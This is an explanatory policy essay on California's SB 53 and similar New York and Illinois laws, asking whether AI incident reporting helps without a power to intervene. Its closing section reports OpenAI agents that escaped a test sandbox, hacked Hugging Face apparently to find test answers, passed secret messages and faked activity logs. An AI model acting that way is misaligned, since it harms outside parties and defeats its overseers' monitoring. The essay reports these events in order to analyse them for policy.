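# Whether early warning about AI changes outcomes when governments lack the power to act on it

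## What the transparency laws report, and what they let governments do

Several American states have approved laws requiring the companies that build the most capable AI models to publish their safety procedures and report certain serious incidents to a public authority. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois has approved its own law, SB 315. SB 53 lets the state penalize developers that fail to disclose or report, but it does not let the state restrict the models themselves.

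Legislators wanted these laws to provide early warning, meaning that a government learns about a dangerous AI capability or incident before any resulting harm has spread. Authority to act is a separate legal power to order a developer or another party to delay, change, restrict, withdraw or shut down a model. A government can have either one without the other, and the dispute over SB 53 is largely about how useful early warning is without authority to act.

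A warning changes the outcome only if someone detects the danger, someone tells the government, someone responsible for the matter decides on a response, and someone is able to carry it out. The developer's own testers most often detect the danger, since few others have access to an unreleased model. A law can make detection and reporting work perfectly and still not change the outcome, if nobody has the job of deciding on a response or nobody has the means to carry it out. Even an agency with sweeping powers can't act on an incident it never hears about because the developer didn't notice it or didn't have to report it.

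The options at the last step depend partly on how a model reaches its users. A closed model runs on computers that the developer owns or rents, and customers send requests to it. The developer can alter the model, cut off a user or withdraw it. An open-weight model has weights, the numerical parameters set during training, that anyone can download, run and alter, and nobody can recall it. An order to withdraw a closed model is therefore much less effective once an equally capable open-weight model exists. The open-weight lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one.

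### Who SB 53 covers, and what they publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) begins with findings that describe its purpose. It is meant to "alert policymakers and the public to serious risks and harms" from the most advanced systems and, through prompt incident reports, to let the government "monitor, assess, and respond effectively" if threatening capabilities emerge. In another finding, the Legislature wanted more openness but accepted that safety would still depend partly on how careful developers are.

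The act covers frontier developers, which are those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Computing used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications counts towards the total. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. The threshold measures how much computing went into a model, which is a weak guide to what the model can do. A model below the threshold falls outside the act even if it has the same dangerous ability as one above it, and the Legislature conceded in its findings that such models might eventually need further legislation. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update these definitions, but only the Legislature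 can change them.

Information leaves the developer by six routes:

| What | Who provides it | When | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI framework | Large frontier developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | The public, with redactions |
| Transparency report | All frontier developers, with risk assessments from large ones | Before or at deployment of a new or substantially modified model | The public, with redactions |
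| Summary of risk assessments for internal use | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Critical safety incident report | All frontier developers | Within 15 days of discovery | Cal OES, in confidence |
| Notice of an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | All frontier developers | Within 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
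| Employee disclosure | Staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | At any time | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain colleagues |

Cal OES is the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services, whose usual business is disasters.

The frontier AI framework is a document in which a company sets out how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. The act lists ten topics for it, including the capability thresholds at which the company considers a model dangerous, the safeguards it applies at those thresholds, the security of unreleased weights, the use of outside evaluators, and the risk that a model used internally circumvents oversight. The act does not set the thresholds or the safeguards. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), analysing a July draft with the same approach, noted that the bill "does not prescribe any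 particular standards" and only requires developers to explain what they do. Once a developer publishes its framework, however, it must comply with it.

Smaller frontier developers must publish a transparency report that gives a model's release date, languages, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the developer. Large ones must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the technical document that many companies already publish with a new model. The timing limits the reports' value as early warning, because a report published on the day of release can alert the state to a capability only when customers already have it. The same duty and timetable apply to open-weight releases, since the act's definition of deployment includes making a model available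 for copying and modification, and an open-weight model cannot be withdrawn once it is released.

Developers may redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe the nature of each redaction, justify it, and keep the full text for five years. The act itself gives no agency a right to read the full text, but the retention rule is presumably meant to let investigators request it later.

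### What the state hears in confidence

Companies often run a model internally before they sell it, and the summaries of internal-use assessments are the only regular reports under SB 53 that can reveal a capability before release. Developers must send Cal OES these summaries but not the assessments themselves. The default interval is three months, which is long in a field where companies release new models every few weeks, and a developer may specify a different schedule if it is reasonable. Within Cal OES, only staff with a specific need to know may see reports on internal use. The July draft would have required developers to publish the assessments.

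Incident reports should be faster. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to the portal where developers and members of the public can file them. The portal also takes the internal-use summaries. Whether an event is reported there depends on two definitions.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model, or its storage, use or deployment of one, will materially contribute to a very large harm from a single incident. To qualify, the incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause property damage or losses above $1 billion. A fall in share prices does not count. The incident must also involve the model in one of these kinds of conduct:

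- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible elsewhere in substantially similar form, risks from lawful federal government activity, and harm done by a model in combination with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

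A critical safety incident, the thing a developer has to report, is one of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, modifies them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. Harm results because a catastrophic risk has materialised.
3. A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and only where the manner of it demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

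The first three require that someone has already been harmed. Only the fourth can apply before then, and its two qualifiers narrow it considerably. The exclusion for evaluations makes sense, because testers deliberately create situations that could lead models to deceive, and would otherwise have to report every test in which a model did. The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to apply, since the developer must first judge whether an odd episode in its own systems indicates a greater risk of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage.

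These categories leave out some events that readers might expect them to cover. If thieves copy a frontier model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first category does not apply, even though the thieves could post the weights online and turn a closed model into an open one. If an autonomous model causes $200 million in damage to computer systems, the third category does not apply, and the second most naturally reads as covering only harm on a catastrophic scale. If testers discover that a model can help design a biological weapon, that counts as a capability rather than an incident, and the state learns of it through an internal-use summary or on release day. This is hard to reconcile with the finding quoted above, which promises the government timely notice when advanced capabilities emerge.

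These gaps come from late changes to the bill. In the July text, unauthorised access to weights was reportable whether or not anyone was injured, loss of control counted if it damaged "rights in money or property", and deception by a model was reportable even if it did not demonstrate increased catastrophic risk. By September, the bill's author had narrowed certain categories to events that "actually result in harm", one of about a dozen concessions to opponents (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025, second analysis). The narrow wording was soon in dispute. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and by August OpenAI itself was asking the state to strengthen the act (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

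The developer has 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, so if detection is slow, the report can arrive more than 15 days after the incident occurred. The report only has to include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The 24-hour notice goes to the authority appropriate to the incident, which may not be Cal OES.

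Employees offer a partial check on a developer that stays silent. A frontier developer may not retaliate against a covered employee for speaking up if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that it has violated the act. Covered employees are those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. This excludes most of a company's staff, though California's general whistleblower law still protects the others when they report violations. The act defines a critical safety incident slightly more widely for employees than for company reports, so theft of weights counts if it leads to property damage, even without injury. An employee responsible for managing that risk is therefore protected when speaking up about such a theft,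 even though the company may have no duty to report it.

### What California may do with a report

Cal OES must review the incident reports that developers send and may review those from the public. The act sets no deadline for the review and no test for turning its result into a decision. Cal OES or the Attorney General may, but need not, pass incident reports and employee disclosures on to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets, public safety, the developer's cybersecurity and national security. The act therefore provides for the second of the four steps in some detail but does not assign the third to any particular body.

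The reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, so a journalist or a hospital's security team cannot obtain them by request. The Legislature reasoned that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident, which is more persuasive for an unrepaired software flaw than for an incident long closed. Cal OES must also give the Legislature and the Governor an anonymised, aggregated report each year. *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, an entry in California's register of agency reports, gives the first due date as 1 January 2027. Lawmakers could therefore wait almost a year to read about an incident from the law's first weeks in this report, which would not name the developer.

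California might also stop receiving incident reports. Cal OES may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to the state's or stricter. A developer that declares its intent to follow the federal rules then meets the state's incident-reporting duties by following them, and those rules need not require any report to the state.

A large frontier developer is liable for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its framework, or fails to comply with that framework. Only the Attorney General can sue for it. The penalty does not apply to smaller frontier developers, although they must also report incidents. Even for the large developer with the lowest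 revenue, $1 million is under 0.2% of a year's revenue. The July draft did not specify the amount, and a later version set the maximum at $10 million before the sponsors accepted $1 million.

SB 53 comes closest to controlling a model by requiring a company to comply with its own framework. Suppose a company promises in its framework not to release any model above a certain threshold until specified safeguards are in place. If it releases one anyway, it has broken the law and the Attorney General can seek the penalty, but the act gives the state no means of stopping the release. The company also chooses the threshold, and it can change the promise by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

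SB 53 does not let Cal OES, the Attorney General or the Governor order a developer to delay a launch, restrict access, withdraw a model or shut one down. It requires no licence or approval before release and gives the state no right to test models itself. The only injunctions the act mentions protect employees from retaliation. The act also removes some authority that local governments might have had, because it overrides any rule that a California city or county has adopted since the start of 2025 specifically on frontier developers' management of catastrophic risk.

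Some governments can still act under other laws. When California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, he relied on consumer-protection and public-nuisance law and asked for a court order directing the company to test and develop its models safely, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The federal government has used trade law. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes the government's response after the AI company Anthropic released its Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026, following reports that the model could find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. The White House considered mandatory review before release but settled in June for a voluntary scheme. That same month, it used an export-control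 directive to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for anyone who was not a US citizen. The federal government had authority to act in that case, but restricting access by nationality is an odd way to address a danger that a citizen could cause just as well.

### The stronger bills

A year before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, also written by Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers to adopt safety protocols and build in the ability to shut a model down before training began, and to assess risks and apply safeguards before release, subject to third-party audit. It would also have prohibited the release or use of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm, and created a Board of Frontier Models to provide oversight. CSIS notes that the shutdown provision, or "kill switch", was among the bill's most controversial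 parts. The provision would not have let officials order a shutdown, but a state that wanted to order one would have known that developers had the means to carry it out. Under SB 53, the state would not know this. A July amendment would have made developers disclose whether they could shut a model down, but the ten topics in the enacted text leave this out.

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, he accepted that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he refused a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems. He then convened a group of experts, and SB 53 followed from their recommendations in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). The missing authority was therefore a choice, and Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe the reasoning behind it in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement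 the act. They present an evidence dilemma in which rules made too early may entrench ineffective policies and rules made too late may leave society exposed, so the state should first make developers produce evidence and then legislate on it. They also write that this approach empowers government bodies to verify companies' claims. The enacted text is rather weak here, since it requires no outside audit and leaves most of the checking to the companies' own documents. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves say that California needs better means of evaluation and fuller reporting of serious incidents.

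New York's RAISE Act was also stronger in its early form than in its final one. The version legislators first passed in June 2025 would have barred a developer from releasing a model that the developer itself determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", with the threshold set at 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damages, according to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general, who could also have read their unredacted safety protocols. According to the National Law Review, the act's list of incidents before amendment included theft or escape of model weights, critical failure of controls and unauthorised use, which made the list closer to the one in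 SB 53's July draft than to the one in SB 53's final text.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that it be changed, objecting that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amended act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as SB 53 and defines catastrophic risk in the same way. Two remaining differences bear on early warning. New York gives developers 72 hours to report, while California gives them 15 days. New York also places the law under a new office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules, whereas Cal OES may make rules under SB 53 only to recognise federal equivalents.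 If New York's office finds that the reports it receives arrive too late or contain too little, it may be able to fix some of this without a new statute.

In Illinois, SB 315 requires yearly independent audits from 2028. New York and California both drafted similar requirements but dropped them before their bills were signed. Audits strengthen detection and reporting because an auditor can find what a developer overlooked or chose to leave out. They do not give governments the power to intervene, and CSIS found no shutdown obligation in any of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. CSIS reads the record to June 2026 as showing that the heavier approaches failed and the ones that resembled existing company practice became law.

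California has since moved some way towards Illinois's approach. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, Newsom signed two bills in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of AI systems' compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

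## The argument that knowledge without authority changes little

Critics of SB 53 object that a government gains little by learning about a danger it can't act on. They usually add that the reports contain poor information and that the offices receiving them lack the staff and procedures to use it. Each objection calls for a different remedy. Audits and tighter disclosure rules would improve the information, and money and technical staff would help the offices, but only a new legal power would let a state stop a release.

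In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found related faults in laws that require developers to describe their training data, such as California's AB 2013. They describe three fallacies, each involving a gap. The specification gap is between a disclosure law's goal and the disclosures it requires. The enforcement gap is between what companies must disclose and any mechanism for ensuring that they do so accurately. The impact gap is between the disclosed information and a change in what developers do or what the public understands. They were not writing about SB 53, but it has the same gaps. For example, the California Legislature wanted timely notice of dangerous capabilities, but it defined most reportable incidents so that harm must occur first.

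### Whether the information is good enough

Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* scores the act, SB 53, against ten principles from a framework for AI oversight. It rates the act no higher than "partial" on any of them, and only "vague" on safety, accountability and governance, because the act has no ban on deploying dangerous models, no mandatory audits and no dedicated regulator. The analysis concludes that catastrophic risk calls for demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". For example, if a developer writes in its framework that it tests whether its models can help with biological weapons, the state learns of that plan but has no routine way to find out whether the test is any good.

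Scores like these are weak evidence, since a checklist can't show how much difference a missing item would make. Two of the act's lowest marks are for explainability and the handling of training data, which have little to do with early warning. But the point about verification doesn't depend on the scores. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington advocacy group, calls SB 53 a good first step but notes that it provides no systematic way to check whether companies keep their commitments, so enforcement has to start from press reports, whistleblowers or the Attorney General's own suspicions. The group adds that the act sets no minimum for those commitments. In the group's example, a company could write that it does essentially nothing about catastrophic risks because it considers them unimportant. A company that cares about its reputation is unlikely to write that, but it might well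 promise something vague.

Some dangers may never be reported. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act does not require a company to tell Cal OES about a specific and substantial danger to the public that its own work creates. It leaves such reporting to a loosely defined group of employees, whom it protects from retaliation. The protection doesn't cover outside evaluators or contractors, although frontier companies often hire contractors to attack their models in search of weaknesses. The state can fine a company only $10,000 per violation for retaliating, though the employee can also sue. A cyberattack that a person directs falls outside the act's definition of catastrophic risk, however large the attack is.

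It isn't even clear to outsiders which companies must report. The Institute for Law & AI wrote that, as of 26 January 2026, xAI and OpenAI were the only publicly known frontier developers, and OpenAI the only large one. Stanford Law School's *California’s Disclosure Gambit*, an essay on the same act, claims that no current model meets the computing threshold. Companies often keep their training compute secret, so the true number may be higher than either source suggests. A journalist who wanted to check whether a developer had skipped a report would first have to establish that the developer was required to file one.

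Audits would help with much of this, but auditors may not be fully independent of the companies they audit. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October 2026 that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies keep working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

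### Whether the offices can use it

Even if the reports are accurate, someone at Cal OES has to recognise when an odd incident in an AI company's internal systems is more serious than it looks. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both Cal OES and the Attorney General need specialised expertise to do this. The act also divides the evidence between the two offices. Developers send incident reports to Cal OES, but an employee who warns of a catastrophic risk that breaks no law is protected for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority, not for telling Cal OES. One office could therefore have the company's account of a model while the other has a worried employee's. The Institute urges the two offices to work closely together.

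Limited capacity is another problem for the Attorney General's office. As the Stanford essay notes, people injured by a model can't sue under SB 53, so every case depends on an office that also handles consumer protection, antitrust, environmental law and civil rights. The office also can't adjust the law in response to what it learns. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*, earlier drafts let the Attorney General make rules about the act's main definitions, but the final version removed this power.

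A shortage of expertise is probably the easiest of these weaknesses to fix, and California has made a start. Michael Chen, who contributed to Carnegie's *Trust but Verify*, has since moved from Oxford to Cal OES, according to the report's list of contributors. *Trust but Verify*, by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, treats the sorting of incident reports as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. But expertise may not be enough if there is too much to check. Shen and colleagues point out that the two federal agencies for food labelling both gave up checking labels by random sampling, even though they have large scientific staffs.

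### Whether anyone has the power to act

Better reports and expert readers would not resolve the complaint that governments lack the power to act. The Institute for Law & AI notes that Cal OES lacks clear powers to make companies change their behaviour, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to intervene unless someone has broken the law. It adds that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over these risks. It therefore finds it "unclear what consequences these reports will entail".

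Americans for Responsible Innovation describes the hardest case, in which a company discovers a substantial catastrophic risk in a model that customers are already using. The group says SB 53 "contains no requirement to mitigate that risk in any way". This is slightly overstated, because the company's own framework may require mitigation, but the company can rewrite that framework. The group wants any federal law to empower government experts to plan for such emergencies and give them legal authority to respond.

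California's government now accepts much of this argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation quotes Governor Newsom as saying that SB 53 "does a little, not enough". In November 2026 his office released recommendations for a stronger law. In the press release, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), it predicted that dangerous incidents would become more frequent without strict checks and "authority to act when required". The recommendations call for both independent testing and a power to order shutdowns, so the state evidently thinks it needs better information as well as the power to act.

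### What a warning is worth

Decision theory has a way of stating the complaint about power exactly. The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because the decider learned something before choosing. Let *a* be an action the decider could take, *s* the true state of the world, and *U(a,s)* how good the result is when action *a* meets state *s*. For someone who learns the true state, the value of that information is

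$$E\left[\max_a U(a,s)\right] - \max_a E\left[U(a,s)\right]$$

where *E* means the average over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities. In the left-hand term the decider sees the state and then picks the best action for it. In the right-hand term the decider has to pick one action without knowing the state. The difference can't be negative, because a decider who learns the state is free to ignore it. If only one action is available, there is nothing to pick in either term, both reduce to the same average, and the information is worth exactly zero. The same happens if there are several actions but one of them is best in every state.

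Suppose there is a 10% chance that a new model will lead to an attack that does 100 units of harm. A government that has no way to respond has an expected loss of 10 units, whether or not it will receive a warning.

Now suppose the government can prepare, and that preparing adds 4 to its losses but removes 60% of the harm from an attack. Without a warning, it should prepare every time. Its average loss is then 8, which is 4 for preparing plus a 10% chance of losing the remaining 40. With a perfect warning, it prepares only when an attack is coming, so it loses 44 in those cases and nothing in the others, for an average of 4.4. If the warning catches 60% of attacks and never raises a false alarm, the government loses 44 in 6% of cases and 100 in the 4% that the warning misses, for an average of 6.64.

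| Possible response | Warning | Expected loss | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None, partial or perfect | 10 | 0 |
| Preparation | None | 8 | n/a |
| Preparation | Catches 60% of attacks | 6.64 | 1.36 |
| Preparation | Perfect | 4.4 | 3.6 |

The critics' argument from the formula is valid, but it applies only when a government has no useful response to a warning, which is a narrower case than lacking authority over the model. Preparation in this example stands for measures such as repairing software flaws, which a government can carry out or encourage without that authority. Using authority over the model may be much better than preparation, in which case having it would lower the expected loss further.

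### The reply from the law's defenders

Defenders of SB 53 can accept the formula but dispute who the decider is. Cal OES may have few options when it reads a report, but a legislature can pass a law, a court can award damages or issue an order, a buyer can refuse a product, and a software maintainer can repair a flaw. If the information reaches any of them, the formula should count the actions they can take.

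*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes several of these uses. Disclosure lets a government examine AI products before buying them, judge whether rules are needed beyond developers' own safety practices, and direct limited enforcement resources at the right targets. The report also recommends a system for reporting adverse events. According to the report, existing regulators could address some of the risks this system uncovers under their current powers. Where those powers are insufficient, the adverse event reports would show what new authority is needed. California's suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack is an example of an older power applied to an AI incident.

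The defence depends most on legislatures, which have the widest choice of actions and the most to lose from choosing badly. When SB 53 passed, *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (Singer and Phillips-Robins, 2025) presented it as a blueprint for "evidence-generating transparency measures" that other states, and perhaps a future Congress, could copy. A year later Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote that the act "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". They also expect that many governments will want confidence that a model has passed suitable safety tests before they allow its deployment. Governments would need the power to refuse deployment, so they do not seem to oppose authority in principle. The defenders disagree with the critics mainly about order, since they want to learn more before deciding what the power should be, while the critics want it in place before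 the next serious warning.

The value of waiting for better evidence depends on what a legislature loses by waiting. The California Report describes a historical case that supports both waiting and acting early. The designers of the early internet built its protocols for a small community whose members trusted one another, and the security weaknesses proved very hard to remove later. A legislature that fears locking in a similar mistake has good reason to gather evidence first. But researchers had identified the internet's weaknesses long before 1988, when a graduate student's self-replicating program compromised 5–10% of connected machines in a day. Policymakers nevertheless kept responding to single incidents until the chance of structural reform had passed. The California Report draws the lesson that policy windows "do not remain open indefinitely". In terms of the formula, a legislature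 that waits for better information may find that its best action is no longer available when the information arrives.

The people making this defence also did much to design the approach. Singer was a lead writer of both the California Report and the Carnegie study. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar co-led the report, contributed to the study and has since joined Anthropic. They are well placed to explain what the law is for, but their defence needs confirmation from people with less invested in it. The California Report itself states plainly that "transparency alone is insufficient" and calls for independent verification, which SB 53 largely left out.

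### Whether the warning reaches someone who can use it

The defenders' reply works only if the information reaches the legislature, the court, the buyer or the software maintainer while they can still use it. The public transparency reports may come too late. The incident reports and internal-use summaries are the most likely to give early warning, but the California Legislature kept them confidential.

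Without help from Cal OES or the Attorney General, a lawmaker may see only an anonymised yearly summary. A hospital choosing an AI product can read the developer's published safety documents but not its incident reports. Someone who maintains software that a model has broken into has to rely on the developer or an official to get in touch. Much of the problem goes away if the two offices use their discretion to share reports quickly, but the act does not require them to. Employees cannot reliably make the information public either, because the act does not explicitly protect those who do, even when danger is imminent, as the Institute for Law & AI notes.

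This is hard to reconcile with the California Report, which advised that policy should often favour public disclosure because citizens, journalists, academics and civil society are often the first to identify harms from technology, especially when government resources are limited. The report accepted that some information should go only to a government agency or a certified auditor. An unrepaired security flaw is an obvious candidate. But the person who has to repair the flaw still needs to know about it, and requiring Cal OES to tell that person privately would meet both concerns.

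In the invented example, a warning quickly loses value when the state fails to pass it on. Suppose the developer detects 80% of dangerous cases and the state passes 75% of those on to someone who can prepare. The warning then reaches that person in 60% of dangerous cases, and the expected loss is the 6.64 worked out above. If the state passes on only 40%, the warning reaches them in 32% of dangerous cases, and relying on it would bring an expected loss of about 8.2. Preparing every time brings a loss of 8, so it is the better choice and the warning adds nothing. With these numbers, the warning is useful only if it reaches someone who can prepare in more than about 36% of dangerous cases.

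Delay has a similar effect. Suppose every warning gets through but arrives so late that preparation removes only 24% of the harm instead of 60%. The expected loss from waiting for warnings is then 10% of 80, or 8, which is again no better than preparing early every time. Real preparation has many more forms and costs, so the exact thresholds mean little. But a disclosure system can work some of the time and still be worth nothing to the people it is supposed to help, even when they could prepare usefully.

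Wider circulation could also make companies less candid. Shen and colleagues warn that compliance with AB 2013 exposes developers to lawsuits, so a developer may rationally prefer the modest penalty for disclosing too little. The same could happen under SB 53, where the maximum penalty of $1 million is small compared with the damages a serious incident could bring. If plaintiffs could read every incident report, companies would have a strong reason to decide that borderline incidents did not need to be reported. Confidentiality probably makes the reports franker, but it also keeps them from many of the people whose actions the defenders count on. Whether this is a good trade depends on how readily Cal OES shares what it learns with those people.

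### Whether disclosure delays stronger law

Information can't have negative value for a single decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but this guarantee doesn't carry over to politics, where passing a disclosure law may change what legislators are willing to do next. If they would otherwise have passed something stronger, a weak law could leave the public worse off than no law. Shen and colleagues cite the scholar Zalnieriute, who calls one version of this "transparency-washing", in which companies benefit because disclosure gives the illusion of substantive change. The Stanford essay raises the same suspicion, describing SB 53 as creating an "appearance of regulatory oversight".

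This could happen if legislators became complacent and felt that they had dealt with the problem, or if a weak law at one level of government legally overrode stronger laws below it. The California Report describes how tobacco companies lobbied for a weak warning and opposed stronger ones, including a skull and crossbones that a South Dakota bill would have required. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only the single line the companies had lobbied for, which said on cigarette packs that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Weaker federal regulation then pre-empted the states' more assertive efforts.

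California has shown little sign of complacency so far. In February 2026 Senator Wiener, who wrote SB 53, predicted that requirements for outside audits could return under the next governor, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). That September Governor Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047, signed two bills on AI auditing, though they don't require audits of every frontier developer. By late November, less than 14 months after signing SB 53, he had draft legislation for an emergency shutdown power and wanted it passed within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

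These events don't show how SB 53 affected demand for stronger law. CalMatters reports that Newsom convened his expert panel after high-profile cyberattacks by AI agents, and those attacks might have led to the same proposals even without SB 53. Nobody can observe what would have happened in 2026 if California had had no disclosure law, or if SB 1047 had already been in force.

The override, which would come from Washington, seems the more serious danger. Wiener said in February that SB 53 would make a good national standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation considers it "woefully inadequate as a federal framework". The group's reasons include that Congress can take years to update a law even when most people agree it should, while California's Legislature passes hundreds of bills a year. It wants any federal version to let an agency adjust which developers the law covers and what they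 must report. A federal copy of SB 53 that also barred states from going further could stop California from adding the shutdown power its governor now wants.

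## From incident to new legislation: California after the Hugging Face attack

Defenders of SB 53 expect legislatures to learn from what developers disclose and then pass better laws. California had an incident to learn from in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. By early December the state had an executive order, a long report and several draft bills, but SB 53 had not changed. Almost all the information behind this response came from outside the act's reporting system.

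### The attack and its disclosure

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was running an internal test of how well its models could hack, and had switched off the filters that normally stop them from attacking other computers. The models were acting as agents, which means they carried out a series of actions by themselves in pursuit of a goal. They were supposed to stay inside an isolated test environment, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, apparently because they had reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test.

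OpenAI dates the attack to 11–13 July in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). Hugging Face detected the intrusion and ended it without outside help. On 16 July it described the attack publicly, counting more than 17,000 automated actions within a few hours. On 20 July OpenAI connected the attack with its own testing, and it had announced the link by 21 July. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that around 1,200 agents had found a message board inside OpenAI's systems, where they left one another secret messages, and that 700 of them joined the attack.

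Hugging Face had no early warning, since it learned about the agents by finding them in its systems. For everyone else, the attack was a warning about what similar agents might do to a bank or a water utility, and it came while the harm was still fairly small. The attack is therefore a reasonable test of whether warnings lead to law, and probably an easy one, because the warning was public and hard to ignore.

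### Why nobody had to report it

On 10 August, the California Assembly's privacy committee held a hearing on the attack. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told the committee that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

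Most of the act's definition of a critical safety incident clearly doesn't fit the attack. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but the act counts loss of control only if someone is killed or injured, and the damage at Hugging Face was far below the scale the act treats as catastrophic.

It is harder to say whether the incident fits the category for models that deceive their developer to subvert its controls or monitoring. In late August METR and Redwood Research, another AI research nonprofit, published an investigation for which OpenAI had given them access. They found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which looks a lot like subverting the developer's monitoring.

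KQED attributes the lack of a reporting duty partly to the act's exclusion for evaluations. But that exclusion covers only evaluations designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. A lawyer could therefore argue that the faked logs made the incident reportable, if the agents' behaviour also demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk. Snow testified roughly two weeks before the investigators published their findings, so Cal OES may not have known about the logs when it reached its view. It still defended the act's narrow scope to Mission Local in September.

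The bill's July 2025 draft, with its wider definitions, would have been much more likely to cover the attack. In September 2025, San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line* listed a weakened duty to report hacking incidents among the main problems with the California bill. Legislators had chosen to leave the gap in the reporting duty, and at least one newspaper had pointed it out, more than nine months before the attack by OpenAI's agents.

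It is unclear whether OpenAI sent Cal OES a report anyway. Cal OES's public statements address only whether the company had to report. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, which could include Cal OES. Incident reports are confidential, so the state could have received a voluntary one without the public knowing. OpenAI's regular summaries of the risks from internal use are also confidential, and they might have covered the unreleased model that took part in the attack.

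Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". She also said that none of the frontier companies had met the act's thresholds when it passed.

### What an earlier report could have changed

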